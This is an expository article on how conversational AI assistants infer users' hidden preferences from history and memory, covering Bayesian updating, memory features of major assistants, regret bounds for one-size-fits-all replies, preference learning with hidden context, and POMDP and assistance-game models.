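# Inferring a User's Hidden Features from Interaction History and Memory

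## What an assistant can and cannot see of its user

Conversational AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have little information about their users. The quality of a response often depends on facts missing from the request, such as what the user cares about, already believes and wants today. Inferring a user's hidden features means estimating those facts from the evidence the user leaves behind, mostly in earlier exchanges. In statistics, this is the estimation of an unobserved variable, and it is related to economists' long-standing effort to infer people's preferences from their choices. It became a practical matter for a very large public from 2024 on, when the main providers began to give their assistants memory that lasts beyond a single conversation.

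The *user* is the person using the assistant, the *prompt* is their current message, and the *reply* is the assistant's answer. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT's memory, uses "turn" for one query with its response and "conversation" for an unbroken run of turns. A *session* here is what that paper calls a conversation. A user's *history* is the record of everything the assistant has observed and done with that user across all sessions so far. *Memory* is what the system stores from the history and makes available in later sessions, usually much less than all of it. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the assistant has observed to what it says or does. Two policies can run on the same model and differ only in their inputs, if one receives only the prompt and the other also receives the stored memory.

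A user might write that another company has offered them a better-paid job in another city, and ask whether to accept it. Some people who send that message have thought about it for weeks and want a verdict. Others want the considerations laid out so that they can decide for themselves, and would find a verdict from a machine useless or presumptuous. If both kinds of people type exactly the same words, the right reply depends on a *latent feature*, which is a fact about the user that bears on which reply is right and that the assistant does not observe directly.

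To compare replies, we need a number for how good each one is for a given user. Economists call this number *utility*, and machine-learning researchers more often call it *reward*, especially when a system is trained to increase it. In the job-offer case, we assign utility 1 to the reply that fits the user and utility 0 to the other.

Wanting a verdict is only one of the latent features behind this prompt. Others include the user's values, such as whether they put salary above living near an ailing parent, and their beliefs, such as whether they think, perhaps wrongly, that their present employer is about to cut staff. A *user type*, usually written z, is a full setting of all the latent features. Three features with two possible settings each make eight types, and real users differ in far more than three ways.

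An assistant rarely has only the prompt to work from. Google's October 2026 *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the user's general location, language preferences and type of device among the data Google collects. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use the name on the account. Such details help with a restaurant search, but they reveal almost nothing about whether a user who asks about a new job wants a verdict on it. Much of what would help happens where the assistant cannot see it. An assistant that recommended the job will seldom learn whether the user took it, or was glad a year later, unless the user comes back and mentions it.

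### Updating on what the user does

Suppose the user has talked to the assistant before. Bayes' rule is the standard account of how such evidence should change a probability, and its odds form is the easiest to use by hand. Let V stand for "this user wants a verdict", C for "this user wants the considerations", and e for something the assistant has observed:

P(V | e) / P(C | e) = [P(V) / P(C)] × [P(e | V) / P(e | C)]

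The ratio on the left is the *posterior odds*, the odds after the observation. The first ratio on the right is the *prior odds*, the odds before it. The last is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often users who want a verdict produce that observation than users who want the considerations do.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the rule. Suppose one in four people who ask about a job offer want a verdict, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. In an earlier conversation, the same user asked which of two flats to rent, got a balanced list of pros and cons, and replied "so which one?" If 60% of users who want verdicts would reply that way, and 10% of other users would, the likelihood ratio is 6. The posterior odds are then 6 to 3, and the probability that this user wants a verdict rises from 25% to 67%. A second similar message, from another conversation, would raise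 the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

The second step assumes that the two messages are independent, given what the user wants. If the user wrote both on one rushed afternoon, the second multiplies the odds by less than six. Errors in the two percentages also affect the result. Had the true figures been 30% and 20%, the first message would have raised the probability only from 25% to 33%. If both kinds of user do something equally often, such as saying thank you, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many times the assistant sees it.

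### Users as noisy choosers

The 60% and the 10% have to come from somewhere. A provider could count how users of known type behave, but it seldom knows anyone's type. The usual substitute is a model of behaviour, on which people tend to choose what is better for them and sometimes slip. Suppose the assistant shows two replies side by side, a verdict (A) and a list of considerations (B), and the user picks one. With u(A, z) for the utility of reply A to a user of type z, the standard formula is

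P(user of type z picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [u(A, z) − u(B, z)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, also called the logistic model because the right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap in utility. The number β sets how reliably the user picks the better reply. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and when β is large the user picks the better reply almost every time. Developers use the same formula to train reward models, networks that learn from many people's comparisons to score new replies.

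With the utilities of the job-offer case and β = 1, a user who wants a verdict picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The other 27% of the time, they pick the reply that suits them less, because of haste, inattention, or a list that happened to be well written. A user who wants the considerations picks the verdict 27% of the time. One pick of the verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 73 to 27, about 2.7, and raises the assistant's probability that the user wants a verdict from 25% to about 48%. Three in a row would raise it to 87%. If users were much more careless, with β = 0.1, a user who wants a verdict would pick it only 52.5% of the time, and thirty picks in a row would provide as much evidence as three do at β = 1.

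The model treats choosing the worse reply as a random slip whose frequency depends only on the gap in utility, but people also choose out of habit. A user who always picks the shorter of two replies will look like someone who wants verdicts, since verdicts tend to be short, and more picks will make the assistant more confident in this wrong conclusion.

### How assistants carry information from one session to the next

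All of this requires the conversation about the flats to be available when the user asks about the job, and without a memory feature it is not. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) explains that AI systems by default work only from a context window, a limited stretch of text that typically covers the current conversation. Long-term memory gets round this limit by keeping information in files outside the model. The replies can therefore change between Monday and Friday even if the model stays the same, because the system can add different stored text to Friday's prompt.

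Information gets into and out of that store by three main routes, the oldest of which is a request from the user. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post on the latest version of ChatGPT's memory, the first version, launched in April 2024, saved a fact when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI likens that version to a person who took a few notes and forgot the rest. A Claude user can write "remember this". For Gemini, the examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include a standing request for vegetarian recipes and the fact that the user teaches English. A user who stores the sentence "when I ask for advice, start with your recommendation" has solved the job-offer problem until they want something else. But they have to know that replies go wrong for them when the recommendation doesn't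 come first, and few people think to write that down.

So the providers added memory that saves information without the user asking. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves separate topics during the conversation, while the older design, which remains for some Enterprise customers, rebuilds one summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. The user mentions the change once, and the next conversation starts from the new date. In ChatGPT, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" builds a picture of the user from many past conversations. The first version, in April 2025, supplemented the list of saved facts. The June 2026 version replaces the list as the main basis of memory, though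 OpenAI still lets some users switch back. This version also revises entries as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026". Google lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the content that Gemini generates and Google collects.

In the one sample of stored memories that outsiders have examined, Dash and colleagues found no explicit request behind 96% of 2,050 ChatGPT entries. One of their example entries records that the user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. Such an entry might affect a reply about a job offer, but it is hard to say in which direction.

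The remaining route is retrieval, in which the system keeps old conversations unchanged and searches them when they seem relevant. Claude uses retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches stored passages and adds them to the text from which the model writes its reply. Subscribers on paid plans see each search as a step in the chat, and Anthropic limits the searches so that work inside one project does not draw on another. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches the history when the context is likely to improve the answer, not for every response. Gemini has a comparable setting for past chats. Google's *Make the switch* renames it "memory" and invites people to upload their chat history from rival assistants. ChatGPT and Gemini can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, so for some users the assistant can retrieve the offer letter itself.

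The stated purpose of these features is close to the job-offer problem. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, from August 2025, describes the goal as an assistant that doesn't give you the same answer it would give anyone else. OpenAI publishes pairs of replies to the same prompt, one written without memory and one with it. Asked to plan a few free days in Singapore after a work trip, ChatGPT without memory suggests a tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and either a nature walk or the beach. With memory, it plans the stay around wildlife parks, specifies a hotel with strong air conditioning and avoids crowded food halls, because this user dislikes cramped solo seating. OpenAI chose these pairs to show the feature at its best, and they depend on tastes and constraints that the user had apparently stated in earlier chats. It is harder to tell whether someone wants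 a verdict or the considerations, since most people never say and the system has to infer it from messages like "so which one?"

Rules about what a system may store also affect what it can later take into account. Claude does not save health, religious beliefs, politics and similar topics to memory unless the user turns this on. It never saves some items, including immigration status, even on request. These exclusions can matter a great deal when a user asks about changing jobs. A user with a chronic illness may care most about the new employer's health insurance, and a user whose visa depends on the present employer may not be free to leave. A search of past chats might still find such a fact, but otherwise the user has to repeat it. Google's defaults vary by place. It turned on the use of past chats by default when it extended the setting to all users in Canada, but under EU and UK data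 protection law it relies on the user's consent for Memory.

Users get an incomplete view of what the system holds. ChatGPT offers a memory summary, and Gemini has begun to offer one. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* describes Gemini's summary as bullet points on the user's background, relationships, work and interests. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary may omit details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped the reply. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat may not delete the memory that the system made from it.

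An assistant with such a store can answer the job-offer question better than one that has only the prompt. How much better depends on whether the user's history, or the system's memory of it, contains enough to tell one type of user from another, and on which features would stay hidden even if the user talked to the assistant for years. It also depends on how much privacy the user gives up when the inference succeeds.

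## Why one reply to one prompt cannot suit every user

An assistant that has only the current message must answer the job-offer question without knowing who sent it. Some users will then get a worse reply than they could have had, however capable the model is. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The right reply depends on the user's type, z. For at least two types, no single reply is best for both.
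2. Users of both types send the same prompt.
3. The policy receives only the prompt.

Nothing such a policy receives depends on z, so it must either give both types the same reply or choose at random among several, with the same probabilities for both. Users of at least one type therefore get less than their best reply at least some of the time. This is the *single-shot argument*. A more capable model may write better verdicts and better lists of considerations, but it has no more information about which of them this user wants.

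### How large the loss must be

The *regret* of a reply is how much worse it does for a user than the best reply for that user would have done:

R(a, z) = [highest utility any reply has for z] − u(a, z)

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies the same idea to groups of users. A group's regret is its expected reward under the policy best for it minus its expected reward under the policy in use.

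Take two types, z₁ and z₂. For each possible reply, add up the two regrets, and call the smallest such sum D:

D = min over a of [R(a, z₁) + R(a, z₂)]

Whichever reply the policy gives, the two types' regrets add up to at least D, so at least one type has a regret of D/2 or more. The same is true of expected regret when the policy chooses its reply at random, because the expected regrets are weighted averages of the regrets of the individual replies and so also add up to at least D.

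In the job-offer case, suppose the assistant can also write a mixed reply that sets out the considerations and ends with a cautious recommendation, and that the reply is worth 0.6 to each type of user.

| Reply | Regret of a user who wants a verdict | Regret of a user who wants the considerations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Considerations | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

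The smallest sum is 0.8, so D = 0.8 and the worst-case regret is at least 0.4. Each type's best reply is worth 1, so no policy can guarantee every user more than 0.6. The mixed reply guarantees 0.6. Without it, D would be 1, and the best guarantee would be an expected 0.5, achieved by tossing a coin to choose between the verdict and the considerations.

D/2 is a floor that sometimes no policy reaches. If the mixed reply were worth 0.9 to users who want a verdict and 0.4 to the others, the regrets would be 0.1 and 0.6, and the floor would be 0.35. The best policy would give the mixed reply two-thirds of the time and the bare considerations otherwise, and both types would have an expected regret of 0.4.

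The argument so far concerns the worst-off type of user, but a provider may care more about the average. If one user in four wants a verdict, sending everyone the considerations yields an average utility of 0.75, against 0.6 for the mixed reply, but the users who want a verdict get nothing of value. The mixed reply has the highest average only when between 40% and 60% of users want a verdict.

Researchers disagree about which target is right. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, defend the average. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a user's rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for one type of user doesn't change the data. They prove that a rule that combines the types' rewards for a reply into one score gives the same ranking whatever these constants are only if it is a weighted sum. This rules out ranking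 replies by their lowest reward across types, but not minimising the largest regret, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, because the constant cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Both targets require a common scale for different users' gains and losses, which the example assumes.

### Ways out of the argument

For many prompts, one good reply does suit everybody. Everyone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol wants the same number, so D is close to zero. On a question like the job offer, a compromise reply reduces D but doesn't eliminate it. Shirali and colleagues add that a provider may want one policy for all users where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

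A compromise can even do harm. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of user judge summaries. A long summary is worth 4 to the first type, a short one is worth 4 to the second, and each is worth 0 to the other two types. A medium summary is worth 1 to everybody, so it leaves the first two types with a regret of 3 each. A coin toss between long and short would reduce their expected regret to 2 and give the third type a regret of 1. The mixed reply to the job offer is worthwhile only because its value of 0.6 exceeds the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

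The second premise fails when the wording reveals the user's type, as when someone adds "just tell me yes or no". Suppose 30% of each type do this, and the other 70% send the same bare message. The policy can serve the 30% perfectly, but the bound still applies in full to the rest. Average regret for the worse-off type can therefore fall from 0.4 to 0.28, but no further. Wording can also mislead, since someone who politely asks "what should I be thinking about?" may be hoping for an answer.

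The third premise no longer applies to the assistant's next reply if it first asks a clarifying question. If it asks "Would you like my recommendation, or the main points to weigh?", its next reply can draw on the user's answer as well as the prompt. The premise still holds for the question itself, which gives the user no information about the job. If users answer accurately and the extra step reduces each user's benefit by c, both types end up with 1 − c, which is better than the mixed reply as long as c is below 0.4.

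The third premise also fails for a policy that receives the user's history, and the user doesn't have to spend a turn on it. The argument still applies to new users, to people who have turned memory off, and to any two users of different types whose histories look the same. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses "prompt" to mean either a single query or the whole dialogue so far. If a prompt can be a whole dialogue, the bound also applies to histories, and its strength depends on how often users of different types produce the same history.

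### The same problem in the training data

A provider has to learn what different users want before it can tailor replies to them. Much of its evidence comes from comparisons, in which people called *annotators* see two replies to a prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these picks, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, and then train the assistant to write replies that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both methods normally pool all the annotators' picks and ignore who made each one.

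Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for any information that affects the annotators' answers but that the reward model doesn't receive. It includes the annotators' identities, instructions and lapses of judgment. In the paper's main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions it less. This saves richer students a few seconds of reading but may keep poorer students from finding out how they could pay for college.

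Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training of this kind ranks replies in exactly the order of their *Borda counts*, a measure from an old voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the probability that an annotator prefers it to another reply drawn at random. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, using an identity that they trace back to Zermelo. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each reply must equal the actual one. The predicted win rate rises with the reply's score, so a reply with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

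The Borda count measures how often people prefer a reply, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three replies. The first is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. The second is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest. The third is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair a majority prefers the reply with the higher average. Yet the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so training ranks the second reply highest, although its average is less than half that of the first. This happens because 90% of people prefer the second reply to the third, while only 60% prefer the first to the third.

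The ranking also depends on which alternatives the annotators see. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew survey questions, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed in 306 of the questions, and the top option changed in 136. By the same rule, DPO would favour the medium-length summaries because they win often enough, even though two in three types of user would much prefer something else.

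Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training still ranks replies by their average utility if hidden context disturbs every reply independently and in the same way, as pure carelessness might. Wanting a verdict does not meet this condition, because it makes one reply better and the other worse.

Developers can detect hidden context without having recorded it. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public set of comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25% of tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. They then trained models that output a spread of scores for each reply. In one version, the replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53%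 for the mixture. In the best case, ranking replies by the bottom 1% of their spread cut the jailbreak figure to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. Developers can use a wide spread as a sign that people or criteria disagree about a reply, but not to identify the users who would want it.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Changing the voting rule would not recover the lost information. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations that compare a new reply with an old one worth 0 to everybody. In one population, half the people value the new reply at 3 and half at −1. In the other, half value it at 1 and half at −3. Both populations split their votes evenly, but the new reply is better on average in the first and worse in the second. No method that uses only the votes can be right about both, even though the annotators in this proof never make mistakes.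 A record of who gave which answer would let the developer sort people into two camps and give each camp what it prefers, but it would still not show how strong those preferences are.

Real annotators make mistakes, but less often when they care more, so their error rates give some information about how strongly they prefer one reply to another. Even with this information, Shirali and colleagues show in Proposition 5.1 that anonymous data are not enough to rank replies by average reward. Under any smooth model of noisy choice, including Bradley-Terry, and with at least two replies and two user types, no method using a bounded amount of anonymous data can produce this ranking even slightly more reliably than chance across every possible population.

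One proof starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number γ, and adds enough indifferent people that the original members make up only a fraction 1/γ of the total. The average reward of each reply stays the same. But as γ grows, nearly every answer comes from someone indifferent, so the data approach a series of coin tosses, whatever the correct ranking is. To beat chance for every population, a method would have to give each possible ranking more than an equal share of probability on the same coin-toss data. That is impossible, because those probabilities would add up to more than one.

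The proof needs a few people with enormous rewards, but more modest rewards can also cause a mistake. In another of their examples, 90% of users slightly prefer reply B to reply A (a reward of 1 for B and 0.5 for A), and 10% find B offensive (−10 for B and 0.5 for A). Under Bradley-Terry with β = 1, B wins about 56% of comparisons, although A has the higher average reward. If every user instead preferred B by 0.24, B would still win about 56% of comparisons, but it would be the right choice.

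We can tell these two populations apart if we record who gave each answer. If each annotator judges the same pair twice, both answers will favour B about 31% of the time in the uniform population and 35% of the time in the divided one. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of answers to estimate how much preferences vary and to make an approximate correction to DPO. They also study a much richer record, in which every user type answers every comparison, and find that training only on the comparisons where all types agree leads to the correct policy. In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated user types who differed over length, this method raised agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7% for directly trained policies, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models.

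*The Sign Estimator* (El Gadarri, Aouad and Farias, 2025), however, proposes a different loss function and reports that it recovers the ranking by average utility from anonymous pairwise comparisons under mild assumptions. This is compatible with Proposition 5.1, which covers every possible population. The two populations behind the 56% produce the same data but require opposite rankings, so the assumptions must exclude at least one of them. A developer with only anonymous data has little evidence for checking whether they exclude many real populations.

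More careful annotators can lead to a worse policy, because someone who always picks the better reply gives the same answer whether they care a great deal or hardly at all. For rewards between 0 and 1 and at least three replies, Halpern and colleagues report that the best achievable average reward can exceed that of a policy that always gives the reply with the highest Borda count. In the worst case, the ratio between the two grows at least in proportion to β, the reliability of the annotators' choices.

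### Two options or three

Chidambaram and colleagues ask whether the whole mix of user types can be recovered from the comparisons, which is harder than ranking replies by their average. It cannot be recovered if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose half of all users want a verdict and half want the considerations. With β = 1, the two groups pick the verdict 73% and 27% of the time, which averages to 50%. The average would also be 50% if every user were indifferent, or if the two halves had much stronger preferences. Adding users would make the estimate of 50% more precise but would not distinguish these populations.

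As a remedy, Chidambaram and colleagues propose showing each user three replies and asking for the favourite. If the third is a mixed reply worth exactly 0.5 to both types, every pair still splits evenly in pairwise comparisons. With all three on offer, indifferent users would pick the mixed reply a third of the time, but the divided population picks it only 31% of the time, because most of its members prefer one of the other replies. In this example, it takes about 1,300 users for the difference to exceed two standard errors.

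Fox and colleagues proved the general theorem in econometrics in 2012. If unlimited users each make one choice among three or more options, those choices determine the full distribution of preferences under certain conditions. Each user's reward must be a weighted sum of known features of the reply. The weights can vary between users, but their distribution must not be too extreme. The replies must vary enough along every feature, and which replies a user sees must be unrelated to the user's type. The last condition is easy to arrange with paid annotators but harder to meet in ordinary use, where people choose their own prompts.

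Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with simulated users who each gave one answer and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Letting users choose among three options raised accuracy for the two opposite personalities from 52% and 55% to 58%. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. A model trained with the users' true personality types reached 71% to 77%, so most of the gap remained.

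A record that links many answers to one person makes the third option unnecessary. With enough varied pairs, a single user's choice probabilities determine that user's weights, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has very many features. The mix of types in a population is easier to learn than the weights of any one member. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator are enough to learn this mix under mild conditions. Linked answers can also help show what a disagreement consists of. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, or answers they could not give because they had to choose one of two options.

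Even an assistant that knew the exact mix of users who send a prompt couldn't suit all of them with one reply. In the last step of their method, Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the assistant can't observe a user's type, and they combine the policies they trained for each group into one. On simulated users based on polls from four countries, the combined policy had no regret for Britain, Indonesia or Pakistan but a regret of 1.73 for Mexico, compared with 3.18 for Mexico under ordinary DPO. For the job offer, knowing the mix gives the assistant only the prior odds of each type of user, which are the same for everyone who sends that message.

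## Belief states: how an assistant keeps track of what it does not know

Two people who send the same message about a job offer usually have different histories. An assistant with access to those histories can start with the same odds for both people's hidden features, then update each person's odds with every message. The standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it into AI from operations research. The paper describes a robot in an office building where junctions can look alike. If the robot reacts only to its current sensor readings, it must behave the same way at every junction that looks the same. Similarly, an assistant that sees only the prompt must treat two users who send the same message the same way.

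A POMDP has six parts:

- the possible states of the world, s
- the actions available, a
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a)
- the possible observations, o
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′

For an assistant, the actions are replies and the observations are the user's messages. The state includes the visible conversation and the user's hidden type, z. The reward is the utility u(a, z). In the simplest version, z never changes, although a user's mood or current task does change.

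### The update, step by step

The assistant's *belief state*, b, gives a probability to every possible state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [sum over s of T(s, a, s′) × b(s)] / P(o | a, b)

The sum in brackets is the probability of each state after the action, before the assistant takes the observation into account. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states in which that observation was likely. Dividing by P(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

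If the user's type stays fixed, the prediction step does not change it, and the assistant updates the probability of each type, b(z), by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of the two flats.

Suppose a user who wants verdicts has a 0.8 probability of asking for something shorter after a typical reply, and a user who wants the considerations has a 0.4 probability. The assistant starts by treating the two kinds of user as equally likely, then sees three messages.

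| User's message | Probability if the user wants verdicts | Probability if the user wants considerations | Updated belief that the user wants verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for something shorter | 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Asks for something shorter | 0.8 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Does not ask | 0.2 | 0.6 | 57% |

Each request doubles the odds, and a message without one divides them by three. Four requests in a row would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

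### Why the belief is enough

The three messages would give 57% in any order, so the belief does not record their order. It is still a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that once the assistant has the correct belief, the rest of the history adds no information about the current state. A policy that uses only the belief and the visible conversation can therefore do as well as one that uses the whole history.

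This follows from working backwards from the last reply. Its expected utility is the sum of b(z) × u(a, z) over all types, so two histories that lead to the same belief also have the same best reply. One step earlier, the assistant must also consider what the user might write next and how the belief would change. The probabilities of those messages, and the beliefs that follow from them, depend only on the present belief and the reply. The same argument applies to each earlier reply, so the result holds for a conversation of any length.

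The assistant needs the whole distribution, not just the most likely type. At both 57% and 94%, the user most likely wants verdicts. But the mixed reply from the job-offer example is worth 0.6 to every user, so it is slightly better than a verdict at 57% and much worse at 94%. A memory entry that reads "prefers verdicts" would lose the difference between these two cases.

Even one earlier message can let an assistant get total expected regret below the lower bound from the single-shot argument. If both kinds of user are equally likely at the start, the best policy gives a verdict to users who asked for something shorter and the considerations to everyone else. Expected regret is then 0.2 for users who want verdicts and 0.4 for the others. The sum is 0.6, while no policy that sees only the prompt can get it below 0.8.

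### Assistance games

The 0.8 and the 0.4 are claims about how people behave. *Assistance games* include that behaviour in a model where a human and a machine work towards one objective, which the human knows and the machine must infer. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), the user has a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and the assistant sees every action the user takes. The problem is a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden. The user's policy can be any rule, even a poor one, that gives the probability of each action for a given situation and goal. In two simple computer games with human players, the assistants substantially reduced the players' work.

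Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the user as a second player who can choose to teach. In its example, a human makes two items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, they would make two paperclips when working alone. But a robot that sees this will infer a preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, for a total value of 47.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot will infer that they care about both equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each lowers the value of the human's own items by 0.04 but raises the total by more than 3.

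Finding the best policies for two players with private information is very hard in general, but here the only private information is the human's objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a POMDP. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the human a rule for what to do under each possible objective. The coordinator is then the only decision-maker, and the objective is the only hidden variable. It follows that some optimal pair of policies uses nothing from the history except the current state and the machine's belief about the objective.

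With eight user types and ten possible messages, the coordinator has 10⁸, or 100 million, rules to choose from. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor without losing optimality, using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. The method also works for humans who don't act perfectly.

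Real users keep learning things that the assistant can't see. Someone with a job offer may talk to their partner or hear from their current employer between sessions. Shah and colleagues (2020) define assistance games more broadly, so that each side can have private observations. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, point out that this makes the problem as hard as the general two-player case, for which standard methods take doubly exponential time.

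### The same message can mean different things

How much a message reveals depends on how the user chose it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, illustrate this with building blocks. A human and a robot have placed two blocks and will each add one more, starting with the human. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A human who wants A must place their block at the side, but one who wants B can put it in either place.

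Suppose the robot's model assumes that people build without considering what the robot will infer. A side placement then has a probability of 1 under A and ½ under B, a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as for a request for something shorter. The placement raises the robot's probability of A from b to 2b / (1 + b). If b is 25%, it rises only to 40%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. Whenever b is below a third, a human who wants A has no way to get it, however reliably they choose.

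The result changes if people anticipate the robot's inference. Someone who wants B will put their block on top, because only B requires that. Then only people who want A will place it at the side, so a robot that expects this goes from 25% to 100% on the same evidence. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the human's behaviour *pedagogic* and the robot's interpretation *pragmatic*. They prove that, in the limit of perfectly rational players, this pair of policies is optimal when every goal has its own signal and the human can send it without losing reward.

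Their evidence is mathematical and computational, and the robot's gain depends on people behaving this way. If people who want B still place their block at the side half the time, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape each time they do. If a quarter of people want A, it fails in 37.5% of cases, compared with 25% for the robot with the simpler model. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is easier to steer even if its model of the human is inaccurate. A user who knows which signal to send can at least get shape A, but someone typing "shorter, please" may not know that the request works as a signal.

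An assistant can also be unsure which kind of person it is dealing with. Emmons and colleagues show that a human who does not know the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs from a calibrated prior over that policy. By the same reasoning, an assistant can use a prior over kinds of people. If half of all people are pedagogic, a side placement has a probability of ¼ under B. The likelihood ratio is 4, and the robot's probability of A rises from 25% to 57%.

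### Learning from words as well as choices

A user who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" has chosen a flight and also given a clue about why. If the flight happens to be expensive, the choice alone might suggest that the user likes expensive flights. The wording suggests that the airline mattered more. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that updates on both:

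P(words | preferences, options) = α × P(words chosen to pick out the best option) + (1 − α) × P(words chosen to describe the preferences)

The number α sets how much the speaker cares about getting this flight booked relative to helping the listener make good choices later. Bayes' rule then turns the probabilities of the words into a belief about the preferences.

Lin and colleagues tested this on 2,568 messages from a game in which one person had to book a flight for another, who had preferences over eight flight features. They measured how often each model correctly predicted the best of three flights in new sets of options using the inferred preferences. The full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that used only the flight the words referred to and 57.8% for one that treated the words only as a description of preferences. Guessing would be right 33% of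 the time. Descriptions helped most in the early rounds. In later rounds, people tended to mention the same few features again, while each new choice gave some evidence about all eight.

The researchers assigned the participants' preferences and tested on the 91 games in which the pairs communicated best, so ordinary users may be harder to understand. Lin and colleagues also found that choosing the better of the two simpler models in each round, with hindsight, would raise accuracy to 62.9%. "The cheap JetBlue flight" may describe a general taste or just identify one flight on the screen, and the full model can't always distinguish the two. "Make it shorter" is ambiguous in the same way, since it may apply only to the reply the user has just read.

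### When no hypothesis fits the user

Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses it starts with, so a type with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the user writes. Suppose a user wants the considerations but reads them on a phone, and so asks for something shorter 65% of the time. The assistant's model contains only users who want verdicts and ask for something shorter 80% of the time, and users who want considerations and ask 40% of the time. If the assistant starts with even odds and the user asks for something shorter in 65 of 100 messages, the assistant becomes almost certain, wrongly, that the user wants verdicts, with odds of 2⁶⁵ to 3³⁵, or about 740 to 1.

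This is an instance of a general result. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves that when a model is wrong, the belief ends up, under certain conditions, confined to a set of hypotheses. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theory to much richer models and shows that the belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the true distribution. In the phone example, 80% is closer to 65% by this measure than 40% is, so the belief settles on the type that wants verdicts.

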